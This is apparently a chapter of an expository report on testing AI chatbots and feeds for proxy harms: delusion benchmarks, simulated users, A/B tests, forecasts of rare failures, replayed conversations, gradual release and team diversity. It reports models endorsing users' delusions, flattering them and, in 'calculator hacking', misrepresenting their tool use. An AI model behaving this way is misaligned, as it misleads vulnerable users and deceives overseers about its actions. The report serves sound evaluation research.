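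*Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes ten-turn conversations between GPT-4o-mini and simulated users with varying degrees of paranoia. The chatbot tended to adapt to the paranoia in potentially unhelpful ways. The paper acknowledges that simulated users can reveal little about how human minds respond.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) avoided simulation by using 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots. An earlier study of such logs, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), found that every user had encountered a chatbot that claimed romantic or strong platonic affinity, and one that misrepresented its sentience or abilities. In *DelusionEval*, each model received a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. A judge model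 then checked the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

Models differed widely. Delusional behaviour appeared in 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies and 64.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. When users talked about suicide or violence, GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of replies, while a small Qwen model did so in 5.0%. Larger or newer models weren't always better; expressions of attachment and similar behaviour rose from 13.6% in Claude Haiku 4.5 to 27.0% in the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

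The most important result for testing is that the model failed more often when the conversation history was longer. The histories averaged about 19 messages. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A short test would therefore have made the model look safer than it was for the people who used it most.

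These numbers are rough. The judge's decisions agreed with human annotators' 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.566, which means moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Small differences between models may therefore mean nothing. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again, delusional behaviour appeared in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations, most of which had also used GPT-4o. They expected some drop because they had chosen conversations that went badly. But the original chatbots may have had memory and standing instructions that the test lacked, in which case the test underestimates the danger. Data from 18 people also can't show how common such harm is among all users.

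### How simulated users differ from real ones

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of real and simulated users in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They collected 1,000 real conversations in 16 fields, including mental health, and gave seven simulators the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The six simulators that worked from prompts wrote between 309 and 2,102, and the one trained on real chats wrote 90. Simulated users also tended to express more joy, give more positive feedback and reveal more about themselves. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may be too optimistic.

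The error could be worse for people in distress, who may write very little and leave out the most important fact. If the simulator provides that fact unprompted, the chatbot's task is much easier.

Studies of delusion have checked their simulated users in more limited ways. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two researchers with doctoral training in clinical psychology rated whether individual messages showed the intended level of distress and delusion. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built simulated users from real people's Reddit posts and compared their language with those people's own. These checks help to establish that the messages look right, but not that a real person would react to the chatbot as the simulated one did. *AI Psychosis* also had no real chatbot conversations from the Reddit users to use for comparison.

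"DelusionEval" has the opposite weakness. Its users are real, but their next message is always the one they originally wrote, so the model's replies can't calm them or lead them further astray. A team would do well to use both replayed conversations, for realism, and simulated ones, to see how the model's own replies change the conversation.

### Searching for answers that people like too much

A more direct test for proxy harm is to find the outputs that score highest on the proxy and ask independent judges whether they serve the intended goal. Suppose a company has trained an assistant on users' approval and has a reward model that predicts this approval. The search could go as follows, with invented numbers:

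1. The team collects 200 ordinary requests where approval and benefit might come apart. Users ask about quitting a job to start a business, ignoring a symptom or rebooking a flight.
2. For each request, the assistant writes 64 answers. The team keeps the one with the highest predicted approval and another chosen at random.
3. Judges rate each answer without knowing which is which. A doctor reads the medical answers, and someone checks the flight answers against the booking records.
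4. The judges find serious faults in 24 of the random answers (12%) and 42 of the high-approval answers (21%).

The difference is 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7, so selecting for approval is probably making the advice worse. If both rates had been 12%, approval would merely have been uninformative. The team can repeat the search with 4 and 16 answers per request to see how quickly faults increase with optimisation pressure. It should also read the 42 faulty answers, because if most endorse risky plans, the team will know what to correct in the reward and what to test next time.

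The judges need information that the people who gave approval did not have. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, show why. They had customer service agents talk to simulated customers and checked, mainly from database records, whether each agent had completed its task. Three people then rated 150 of the conversations. Of the conversations they found satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. The researchers chose this sample deliberately, so its high failure rate is not typical, but satisfaction was essentially unrelated to success. In one conversation that broke off halfway, the agent achieved nothing and still got a rating of 4.6 out of 7.

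A judge model that could see the agent's actions and the customer's goal did better. On a larger set of conversations, 20.0% of those it accepted had failed, compared with 32.7% for a judge that saw only the dialogue and 40.2% of all conversations. When two agents were similar in quality, even the better judge chose the worse one in 31% of pairs, with a wide interval of 11.6% to 50.0%. When they were far apart, it did so in fewer than 1% of pairs. This is a serious weakness for release decisions because a new version often differs only slightly from the old one.

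Bodhwani and colleagues got similar results after replacing their simulator with one from another company, though the two simulators could share the same faults. Stronger support comes from a separate set of maths tutoring sessions with human satisfaction ratings. Of the sessions rated at least 8 out of 10, 38.7% were verifiably incorrect.

### The "security theater" dispute

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. The six exercises they studied shared no definition of red-teaming and no standard for reporting. Only three published specific examples of the harmful behaviour found, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developers had fixed it. Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the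 model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that internal teams may have conflicting interests that keep them from recommending against release, while external teams often lack the power to block it.

Red-teaming didn't stop a release in any of the six cases, but this is weaker evidence against red-teaming than it seems. The researchers relied on public reports and news stories, and a company that abandoned a product after red-teaming would have little reason to publicise it. They also don't reject the method. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

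Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft concede that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, and that repeated rounds of testing and repair can only make failures harder to produce. They write that benchmarks compare models on known harms, while a red team can discover new harms, or ones specific to a product, and its findings can become the next benchmark. They also say that their red team plays not only attackers but ordinary users, including people who are grieving or considering self-harm.

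The paper defends the purpose of red-teaming well but says less about how effective it is. Three of its five case studies involve hostile users. The case study on distressed users describes the scenarios and some guidelines still in development, but doesn't give failure rates or say what changed as a result.

The two Data & Society reports set conditions that would meet many of the critics' objections. Friedler and colleagues want outsiders to have access to the system, red-teaming to be one part of a broader assessment, and organisations to commit people and money to repairs before the exercise begins. Singh and colleagues add that the public usually gets to test only finished systems, after developers have chosen the proxy. They want red teams to examine the organisation and the setting as well as the model's answers, as military red teams do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise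 criticises current efforts for concentrating on technical flaws. A red team with this wider brief could have asked Facebook's staff in 2017 why they assumed a comment signalled meaningful contact, without needing a working system.

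## Small trials, simulations and forecasts

A red team can show that a chatbot sometimes talks a patient out of seeking emergency care, but not how many patients this will happen to. Developers estimate such numbers by trying the system on a small group of real users, extrapolating from test results, or simulating its use.

### How an A/B test works and what it misses

In an A/B test, a program randomly assigns each user to the current version (A) or the new one (B), and the company compares the two groups' averages after a set time. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ only by chance and by the version they use. For example, 100,000 people might use each version for a week, with users of A opening the app 10.0 times on average and users of B 10.3 times. The company can calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. If it would hardly ever do so, the new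 version probably caused the gap.

Small trials provide the best available evidence about short-term effects on users, but they can easily miss harm from a proxy objective. Most obviously, the company may measure the proxy itself, which mainly shows whether the optimisation worked. OpenAI did this with thumbs ratings in its trial of the GPT-4o update.

Most tests are also short. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports that a test of a conversational assistant at Meta takes seven days to produce a result, and that candidates compete for limited test slots. A week-long test can show whether people return to the assistant, but it is too short to show whether they have stopped seeing their friends.

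Averages can hide harm to particular groups. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, gives the example of a change that increases viewing time. The increase may be a sign that new users will stay, but among heavy users it may be a sign of fatigue, and they may later leave. If new users far outnumber heavy users, the average will favour the change.

An A/B test leaves out people who don't use the service, and even users in group A may feel the effects of version B. If B makes people write more hostile comments, their friends in A will read those comments too. Both groups get angrier, so the difference between them understates the harm. A company can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns or circles of friends to the same version, but it then has far fewer independent units to compare.

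### No cases among 10,000 testers

Suppose 10,000 people try a new assistant and none of them comes to serious harm. If each person's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3 in 10,000. (After n people without a case, the bound is roughly 3/n.) If the risk were that high, a service with 500 million users would see about 150,000 people seriously harmed.

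The true number may be zero. The trial simply can't rule out 150,000, and even this bound depends on several assumptions:

- The testers are a random sample of the future users, including the most vulnerable.
- One tester's outcome doesn't affect another's.
- Testers use the assistant as much, and for as long, as later users will.
- Staff recognise every case of harm.
- Neither the assistant nor the way people use it changes after the trial.

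If staff notice only half the cases, the bound doubles to 300,000 people. If the trial lasts a week and the weekly risk stays constant, the bound for a full year of use is about 1.5%, or 7.7 million people. To lower the original bound to 500 people, the company would need three million testers with no cases among them.

The calculation also assumes that the harm never happens without the assistant, which is rarely true of the harms people worry about most. If 1% of people would have a mental health crisis during the trial anyway, and the assistant raises this to 1.03%, the increase is again 3 in 10,000. But the company now has to distinguish the extra cases from the rest. It would need about 1.75 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of significance.

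### Guardrail metrics and holdout groups

A *guardrail metric* is a measure that must not worsen if a company is to release a change, however much the main metric improves. For example, a team working on a feed might use the share of surveyed users who say they spent their time well.

Whether a change passes depends on the exact rule. If the share falls by 0.4 percentage points in a test, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 1.3, a rule that blocks only statistically significant declines would let the change through. A smaller, noisier test would be even less likely to block it. A safer rule sets the largest acceptable fall in advance, perhaps one point, and requires the test to rule out anything worse. That rule would block this change, because the interval includes falls of more than one point.

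Guardrails protect only what somebody has thought to measure, and adding more of them produces more false alarms. If 20 independent guardrails each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. Staff may then get used to explaining alarms away.

A company can look for slower effects by keeping a *holdout group*, a small random share of users who stay on the old version for months after everyone else has switched. A 1% holdout from 500 million users contains five million people. If the company can learn who has had a crisis, that is enough people to detect a rise in the share of users who have had one from 1% to 1.03%. By then, the other 495 million people have the new version, and the increase amounts to almost 150,000 extra cases. A holdout can also miss harm that reaches both groups. For example, its members keep the old ranking, but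 they see posts by creators who have adapted to the new one.

### When a short-term measure can replace a long-term one

Few companies can wait months for every result, so they look for early measures that predict later outcomes. A *surrogate index*, which the economist Susan Athey and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines several of these measures into one prediction. Analysts use records of past users to learn, for example, how visits and complaints in the first week relate to whether someone is still a customer a year later. They then apply the resulting formula to both groups in a new test and compare the predictions.

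The method works if the change affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures, and if those measures still predict the outcome as they did in the past. In a simple case, the true long-term effect is

βΔS + γ,

where ΔS is the change in the short-term measure, β is how much each unit of it contributes to the outcome, and γ is any effect that bypasses it. The index estimates only βΔS, so it is right only if γ is zero. For example, a redesign might add two visits in the first week, each worth half a percentage point of retention a year later. The index predicts a gain of one point. But if the redesign also tires people in a way that no first-week measure captures, and this costs 1.5 points, the company will lose half a point of retention.

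Effects often bypass the measures through omitted attributes, so the condition is most doubtful where proxy harm is likely. The method can still work well. Amudala cites an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which predictions from 14 days of data were 95% consistent with outcomes at 63 days, and 79% of the launches they favoured were correct. However, 63 days is a short time for many harms to appear, and predicting customer retention more accurately doesn't make retention a good measure of well-being.

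### Checks on proxies in 2026

PROXIMA is a method for scoring how well an early metric would have guided past decisions. The score is based on how closely the metric's effects correlate with long-term effects across experiments, how often the two have the same sign, and how consistent this is across groups of users. Amudala tried it on 80 simulated A/B tests, 50 made by dividing up data from an advertising trial and 30 from the records of a short-video service. Decisions based on early engagement agreed with decisions based on the long-term metric 98.4% of the time on average.

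That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the early metric favoured release in all 80 tests and the long-term metric in all but one. A company that released every change without testing would have done just as well. Choosing a metric by correlation alone also led to the same decisions.

Within user groups, the early metric's effect pointed in the opposite direction from the overall long-term effect in 13% of cases in the advertising data and 68% in the video data. Amudala acknowledges that some of these reversals may be noise. They also don't prove that anyone was worse off, because the comparison is with the long-term effect on everyone, not on the group itself. But they suggest which groups a team should examine separately.

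Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a more thorough set of checks that they have used at Meta. The checks test whether the cases with known outcomes represent the whole population, whether the proxy matches the outcome for individuals, whether it gives the same overall answer as the outcome, and whether the relationship holds in other settings. In four of six applications, Meta adopted a proxy that had passed, in one case after adjustment. In the other two, it rejected every candidate.

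One of the successful proxies was a model that predicted unpaid bills, which take at least 60 days to show up. In 23 of 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the predicted effect had the same direction as the real one. The proxy was poor at predicting individual outcomes and the exact size of effects, so the team approved it only for deciding whether an effect was positive or negative. Meta now uses it in about 300 experiments a year.

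The rejected proxies were meant to estimate how common scammers were on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed accounts from a queue with a much higher share of suspicious accounts than the platform as a whole. Scams made up 31.9% of this sample, but an estimated 3.0% after the researchers reweighted it to resemble the whole platform. After reweighting, the three proxies caught between 17% and 32% of scams. A proxy can therefore look accurate because of how the test cases were chosen, and this holds even though Meta altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality. Darmon and colleagues also note that their method shows statistical agreement with a recorded outcome, not a causal mechanism. It therefore can't detect damage to something that nobody recorded.

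A September 2026 framework, also from Meta, is designed to predict the results of A/B tests before any user sees the new version. Li and colleagues had candidate assistants respond to 4,832 fixed cases based on real conversations. A classifier estimated how likely the user would be to return within six hours of each answer, and a formula fitted to earlier experiments turned these scores into a predicted effect on engagement. The researchers had 489 comparisons from 27 A/B tests, but their main evidence is the 113 from eight tests that ran after they had finalized the formula. On these, the formula had an F1 score of 81.1%, a measure that combines the accuracy of its calls with the share of real effects it caught. The classifier alone scored 34.3%, and it got the direction of an effect wrong 31 times, compared with zero for the full formula.

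Most of the improvement came from including in the formula whether one model belonged to a higher capability tier than the other. Between models in the same tier, the scores were 66.7% and 63.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Meta mostly needs same-tier comparisons when it chooses between training checkpoints or system prompts.

Li and colleagues warn that engagement is not the same as user welfare. A user may return within six hours because the assistant helped, or because it didn't and they have to try again. Li and colleagues would use predicted engagement to decide which versions to test on users, but never to decide on a launch. This rule is sensible but doesn't remove the risk, because a company that can screen hundreds of versions for predicted engagement selects more strongly for a high score than one that can test only a dozen, and human reviewers will see only the versions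 that pass the screening.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A language model that answers a question safely once may still have a small, measurable chance of answering it badly the next time, and a count of bad answers leaves this chance out. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these chances to forecast failures that never occurred in testing.

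They estimate, for each test query, the probability p that the model's answer will show some unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the share of queries scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), often follows a simple pattern among the highest scores:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

This is a straight line, so the researchers fit it to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the others from extending the line:

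| Share of queries at least this risky | Chance of a bad answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 5.4% | Forecast |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no bad answers. The forecast suggests that the riskiest of a million queries will get a bad answer about one time in 20.

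Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, mainly with requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, but also with multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. In the misuse tests, when they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that accurate 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

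The largest gap they tested was a factor of a thousand, but a popular assistant may handle millions of times more queries than its developers test. They also assumed that the queries after release would be of the same kind as those in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how much that assumption can matter. They forecast the highest probability, among real users' prompts marked as toxic, that an answer would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

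They say an accurate forecast requires the line to stay straight beyond the test data and the test to include the kinds of query that cause the worst behaviour. If one conversation in a million comes from somebody in a psychotic crisis, a test of 1,000 conversations will almost certainly contain none, and the line will show only how the model treats everyone else. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. But it also makes the forecast error a training objective, so a developer would need to check that error on kinds of query not used in training.

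Another approach is to make rare failures more common during testing and then adjust the estimate of their frequency to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling answers from an unsafe version of a model and reweighting them by how likely the original model would be to give them. For a given query, this can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no failure about 95% of the time. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare failures in stages. If each stage keeps the worst tenth of the prompts and generates similar ones, three stages reach behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce excessively long answers. But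 their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they caution that the results do not show how often users will meet the behaviour.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid unrepresentative prompts by using real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the researchers took conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases of GPT-5 models.

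When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation had usually predicted whether it would rise or fall. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's usual tests also cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. The simulated conversations also looked more natural than those in conventional evaluations. A model asked to spot tests flagged at least 98.9% of the conversations in conventional evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

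Forecasting rates was harder. In a preregistered test on GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had done a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering may reduce. In a retrospective analysis, the method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

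A company could use the same approach to look for flattery. It would have worked well for the GPT-4o update, whose flattery was obvious in ordinary conversations. It is less suited to harms that build up over time, because it generates a single reply and doesn't show what the user does next. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their early estimates, but they were tracking behaviour that a grader can recognise in one reply, which isn't true of growing dependence. They also note that a sample of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

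Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With an error of this size, an outside auditor can still tell common failures from rare ones, at least in ordinary chat.

### Simulated feeds and social networks

Researchers can build a simulation to explore how millions of people might react to a new feed and to each other, which replaying old conversations can't show. In a typical simulation of a recommender system, each artificial user has tastes, a rule for choosing what to click, and perhaps a rule for how those tastes change. The program recommends items, records the clicks, retrains on them and repeats this many times. Lehman's model of compulsive use was a small simulation of this general kind. A simulated social network also lets users follow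 each other and share posts, and in recent versions language models write the posts.

A team can run the simulation with different ranking rules to explore effects that no A/B test would capture, such as creators adapting to a new formula. Simulations can also challenge assumptions about causes. In 2025, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reported that partisan echo chambers formed in a simulated network of users played by language models, even without an engagement-ranking algorithm. If real networks behave the same way, changing the ranking may achieve less than critics of these algorithms hope.

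It is hard to establish whether real networks behave as they do in a simulation. Reproducing a familiar pattern is weak support for a simulation, because programs with very different assumptions can all produce echo chambers yet predict different effects from a new ranking. Realistic details aren't enough either. When Williams and colleagues simulated the responses of software tools, another model could barely do better than chance at telling the simulated responses from real ones, but a social simulation could pass such a test and still get people's reactions wrong.

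Designers can better test a simulation by having it predict the effect of a change that they did not use to build it. For example, they could fit a simulation of X to data from before Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, then check whether it predicts that switching on the algorithmic feed shifts political opinions while switching it off does not. If language models simulate the users, the experiment must be too recent for its results to be in their training data.

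Li and colleagues applied a similar standard to simulated conversations. They had an artificial user continue each test conversation and checked whether this improved their predictions of real A/B test results. The F1 score rose from 68.2% with no continuation to 81.9% after three turns, then fell to 76.2% after eight. They chose the best length on the same data, and a broader comparison was inconclusive, but the decline suggests that longer simulations can make predictions less accurate.

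### The argument over gradual release

Since every forecast leaves some doubt, a developer may prefer to release a system gradually, to 1% of users, then 5%, and stop if something goes wrong. This follows Collingridge's advice to make decisions that can be corrected quickly and at little expense. Real users do things that testers don't think of, and each stage lets the developer compare its forecasts with what happened. Supporters can also argue that a company that gives everyone the new version at once is still running an experiment, on far more people and without a control group.

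These arguments are strong when harms appear quickly. But a release stage protects later users only if it lasts longer than the harm takes to appear. OpenAI's GPT-4o update reached everyone in two days, before staff had understood the problem. If the company had held it at 1% of users for a week, most users would probably never have seen the flattery. For emotional dependence or political hostility, a stage might have to last many months, and a small stage would still not show how creators adapt to a new feed.

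Reversing a release also doesn't reverse everything it caused. OpenAI could restore the previous model, but that wouldn't give a job back to someone who had quit on the new model's advice. If the risk of harm is 3 in 10,000 for each user, releasing a model to 1% of a service's 500 million users will harm about 1,500 people. That may be acceptable if the harm is a wasted afternoon, but not if it is a suicide attempt.

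The most difficult objection is about consent. Medical researchers normally have to tell people that they are in a trial and let them refuse, whereas users of an app seldom know which version they have. People who don't use the app have no choice at all, such as a voter whose parties campaign more negatively because a feed's ranking rewards it, or a friend who never gets an apology because a chatbot told the user that none was due. A developer can reply that nobody could ask permission from everyone a product might affect, and that ordinary business decisions affect bystanders too. This reply is reasonable for small changes with mild effects, but less convincing as the possible harm gets more serious.

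Gradual release seems defensible when any harm would appear while the release is still limited, somebody would notice it, the developer could undo it, and most of those at risk had agreed to take part. A new spelling checker would easily meet these conditions, but a chatbot for people in mental health crisis would not. The chatbot's developer should first try it with volunteers who know the risks, while a clinician monitors the conversations.

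## Who is on the team and what they know

Impact assessments, red teams and trials all depend on somebody thinking of what might go wrong. When a system hurts people in a way its makers never considered, critics often say that the team should have been more diverse. This advice tends to merge four claims, each with its own mechanism:

- *Demographic variety helps.* People of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups have had different experiences, so they may overlook different things.
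- *Variety of disciplines helps.* An economist, a nurse and a programmer describe the same problem differently and search for answers in different ways.
- *Domain knowledge helps.* This is knowledge of the field or community where the system will act, as distinct from knowledge of how to build it. Someone who has it may know how a record came to exist, or what staff do when they are under pressure to meet a target.
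- *Involving affected people helps.* They know what the system would do to their own lives, and they have a claim to help decide what counts as harm.

Demographic and disciplinary variety can help a team notice harms by making its members' blind spots overlap less, while domain knowledge helps by raising one person's chance of noticing. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a particular harm. If their chances are independent, at least one will notice it 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). If all three overlook the same things, the figure stays at 30%. A single nurse with a 70% chance would do slightly better than the three independent reviewers together. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they, like the rest of the team, have no way of knowing about the harm.

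### Biased programmers or biased data?

The best evidence on demographic variety comes from a randomised experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked each engineer to write a program that predicts people's maths ability from biographical details on a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 people who were not in the training data, producing 8.2 million predictions. These people had all taken a standardised test for the OECD's international survey of adult skills, so the researchers could check the predictions against real results.

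The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. In their registration of the trial, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call the biased data a "dataset of convenience", a sample that disadvantaged women because it consisted of people who fitted the stereotype about who is good at maths.

| Group | Training data | Extra help | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased sample | None | The baseline for comparison |
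| Better data | Representative sample | None | Less biased predictions, and more hours of work |
| Reminder | Biased sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because they varied less, not because they were less biased |
| Guidance | Biased sample | The reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the paper, but most didn't follow it, and the programs were worse than with the reminder alone |

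The researchers also varied the engineers' incentives, such as the mark students needed to pass and the extra credit for greater accuracy. To test directly for discrimination, they had the programs score pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of representative data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had it. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that engineers put in more hours because each extra hour achieves more with good data. Comparing only the datasets would miss this effect.

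Engineers who were women or members of minorities did not write detectably less biased programs than the others. Neither did engineers who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test about gender and careers. But engineers of the same gender tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's.

The headline of VentureBeat's *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias* presents a finding about pairs of programs as if it were about individuals, although the article itself says that individuals of every group were more or less equally biased. On this evidence, a company that replaced a man with a woman and used only her program could expect no less bias. It would benefit only if it combined both programs.

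### What averaging can and cannot correct

Averaging removes some kinds of error and leaves others untouched. Suppose every program underrates women by b points because of the shared training data, and also makes other errors with a standard deviation of σ. If the other errors of two programs have a correlation of ρ, the mean squared error of their average is

b² + σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

In an invented example, b is 6 and σ is 10. One program alone has a typical error of 11.7 points. Averaging two programs reduces this to 11.2 if their errors are highly correlated (ρ = 0.8) and to 10.3 if they are less correlated (ρ = 0.4). In every case the programs still underrate women by 6 points, because b doesn't depend on who is on the team. If two engineers both train their programs on spending as a measure of medical need, the average of their predictions will also rank patients by spending.

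The experiment is a limited guide to hiring. Most of the engineers were on a machine-learning course, with a median of eight months' work experience, and only 60 were freelancers. About 5% were Black or Latino, roughly 20 people across all four groups, so the lack of a detectable difference is weak evidence about them. It is stronger evidence about women, who made up 29%.

A more basic limit is that the researchers gave every engineer the same task. They had already chosen what to predict, and the test scores measured it directly. The experiment therefore can't show whether a more varied team would have questioned the target, and much of the harm from proxy objectives comes from the choice of target. The experiment is strong evidence that a team should fix an unrepresentative sample before expecting its programmers' backgrounds to make up for it.

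### "Diversity trumps ability"

People who recommend varied teams often cite a theorem that Hong and Page published in 2004, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The two researchers argue that a randomly chosen team can do better than a team of the best individuals, because the best become more alike as the pool of candidates grows, and similar people get stuck at the same points in a problem.

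The theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value V, and one best solution x*. An *agent* is a rule that takes any solution and returns one at least as good, and applying the same rule again changes nothing. Agents work in turn, each starting where the last one stopped. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. Every agent gets stuck short of x* from at least one starting point.
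2. At every solution except x*, at least one agent in the pool can move on.
3. One agent is better on average than all the others.

The conclusion is that, if agents are drawn at random from a large enough supply, there are numbers N₁ and N such that N₁ randomly chosen agents outperform the best N₁ agents from a group of N.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is true but trivial once an error is corrected. The theorem also needs a condition that no two solutions have the same value, since otherwise agents could keep moving between equally good solutions without improving. With that condition, the second assumption guarantees that all the agents together will always reach x*, while the first guarantees that the best agent alone sometimes won't.

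Thompson illustrates the proof with six agents, each assigned a number on a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include every number, so a random group of fifty contains all six agents and always finds the best solution. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include the best agent at least fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of that agent, and they get stuck wherever one would. The theorem thus compares a group containing every agent with a group of copies of one agent. Page had written that the claim was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true" and had applied it to choosing 200 employees from thousands of applicants. Thompson replies that employers can't clone applicants, and that ten people painting a house won't all paint the same wall, whereas ten copies of one algorithm would.

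Hong and Page also ran a simulation, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Two thousand points, each with a random value, form a circle. Each agent has three different step sizes between 1 and 20. It tries them in order and moves whenever a step leads to a higher value. Of the 6,840 possible agents, ten chosen at random did better as a group than the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. To test whether diversity was responsible, she built groups with the highest possible diversity score, and they did worse than the median random group.

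Defenders of the result reply that diversity does explain it and that the score is a poor measure of diversity. The lists Thompson published from one of her runs support this reply. Between them, the ten best agents use only 10 of the 20 step sizes, while the ten random agents use 19. The diversity score hardly reflects this difference (120 against 131, out of a possible 135) because it compares lists position by position. It treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, though they contain the same steps. A group can therefore get the highest score while using few different steps, so Thompson's test doesn't rule out an advantage from a wider range of methods.

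This reply helps explain the simulation's result but doesn't establish a general law. When neighbouring solutions have similar values, as they do in many real problems, groups of the best searchers can do better than random groups. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* lists conditions under which a random group explores more widely than a group of experts, including very uneven values and many available methods. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models provide no reliable evidence of when it does.

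### From the theorem to finding harms

The theorem's mechanism does resemble one part of looking for harms. A team that has run out of ideas can continue if somebody approaches the problem differently. Page's *Making the Difference* calls this benefit superadditive, meaning that several tools together can achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone. For example, a nurse might point out that some patients miss appointments because they lack transport, and a statistician might then realise that the missing visits make those patients look healthy.

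The theorem's assumptions fit harm assessment less well. If the best solution stands for a complete list of serious harms, the second assumption is that for every incomplete list, someone in the pool can add to it. A team assessing a new system can't know whether this is true, and that is much of what it needs to find out. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the value of each solution and that no step makes things worse. Reviewers often disagree about whether something is a harm, and their false alarms take up time they could have spent on real harms.

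In the theorem, "diversity" means differences in how people represent and solve problems, and not necessarily differences in race, gender, age or life experience, according to *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, a University of Michigan news release about the study. The two kinds of difference may be related, but that needs evidence for the task in question. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people draw unjustified conclusions when they treat different concepts of diversity as one.

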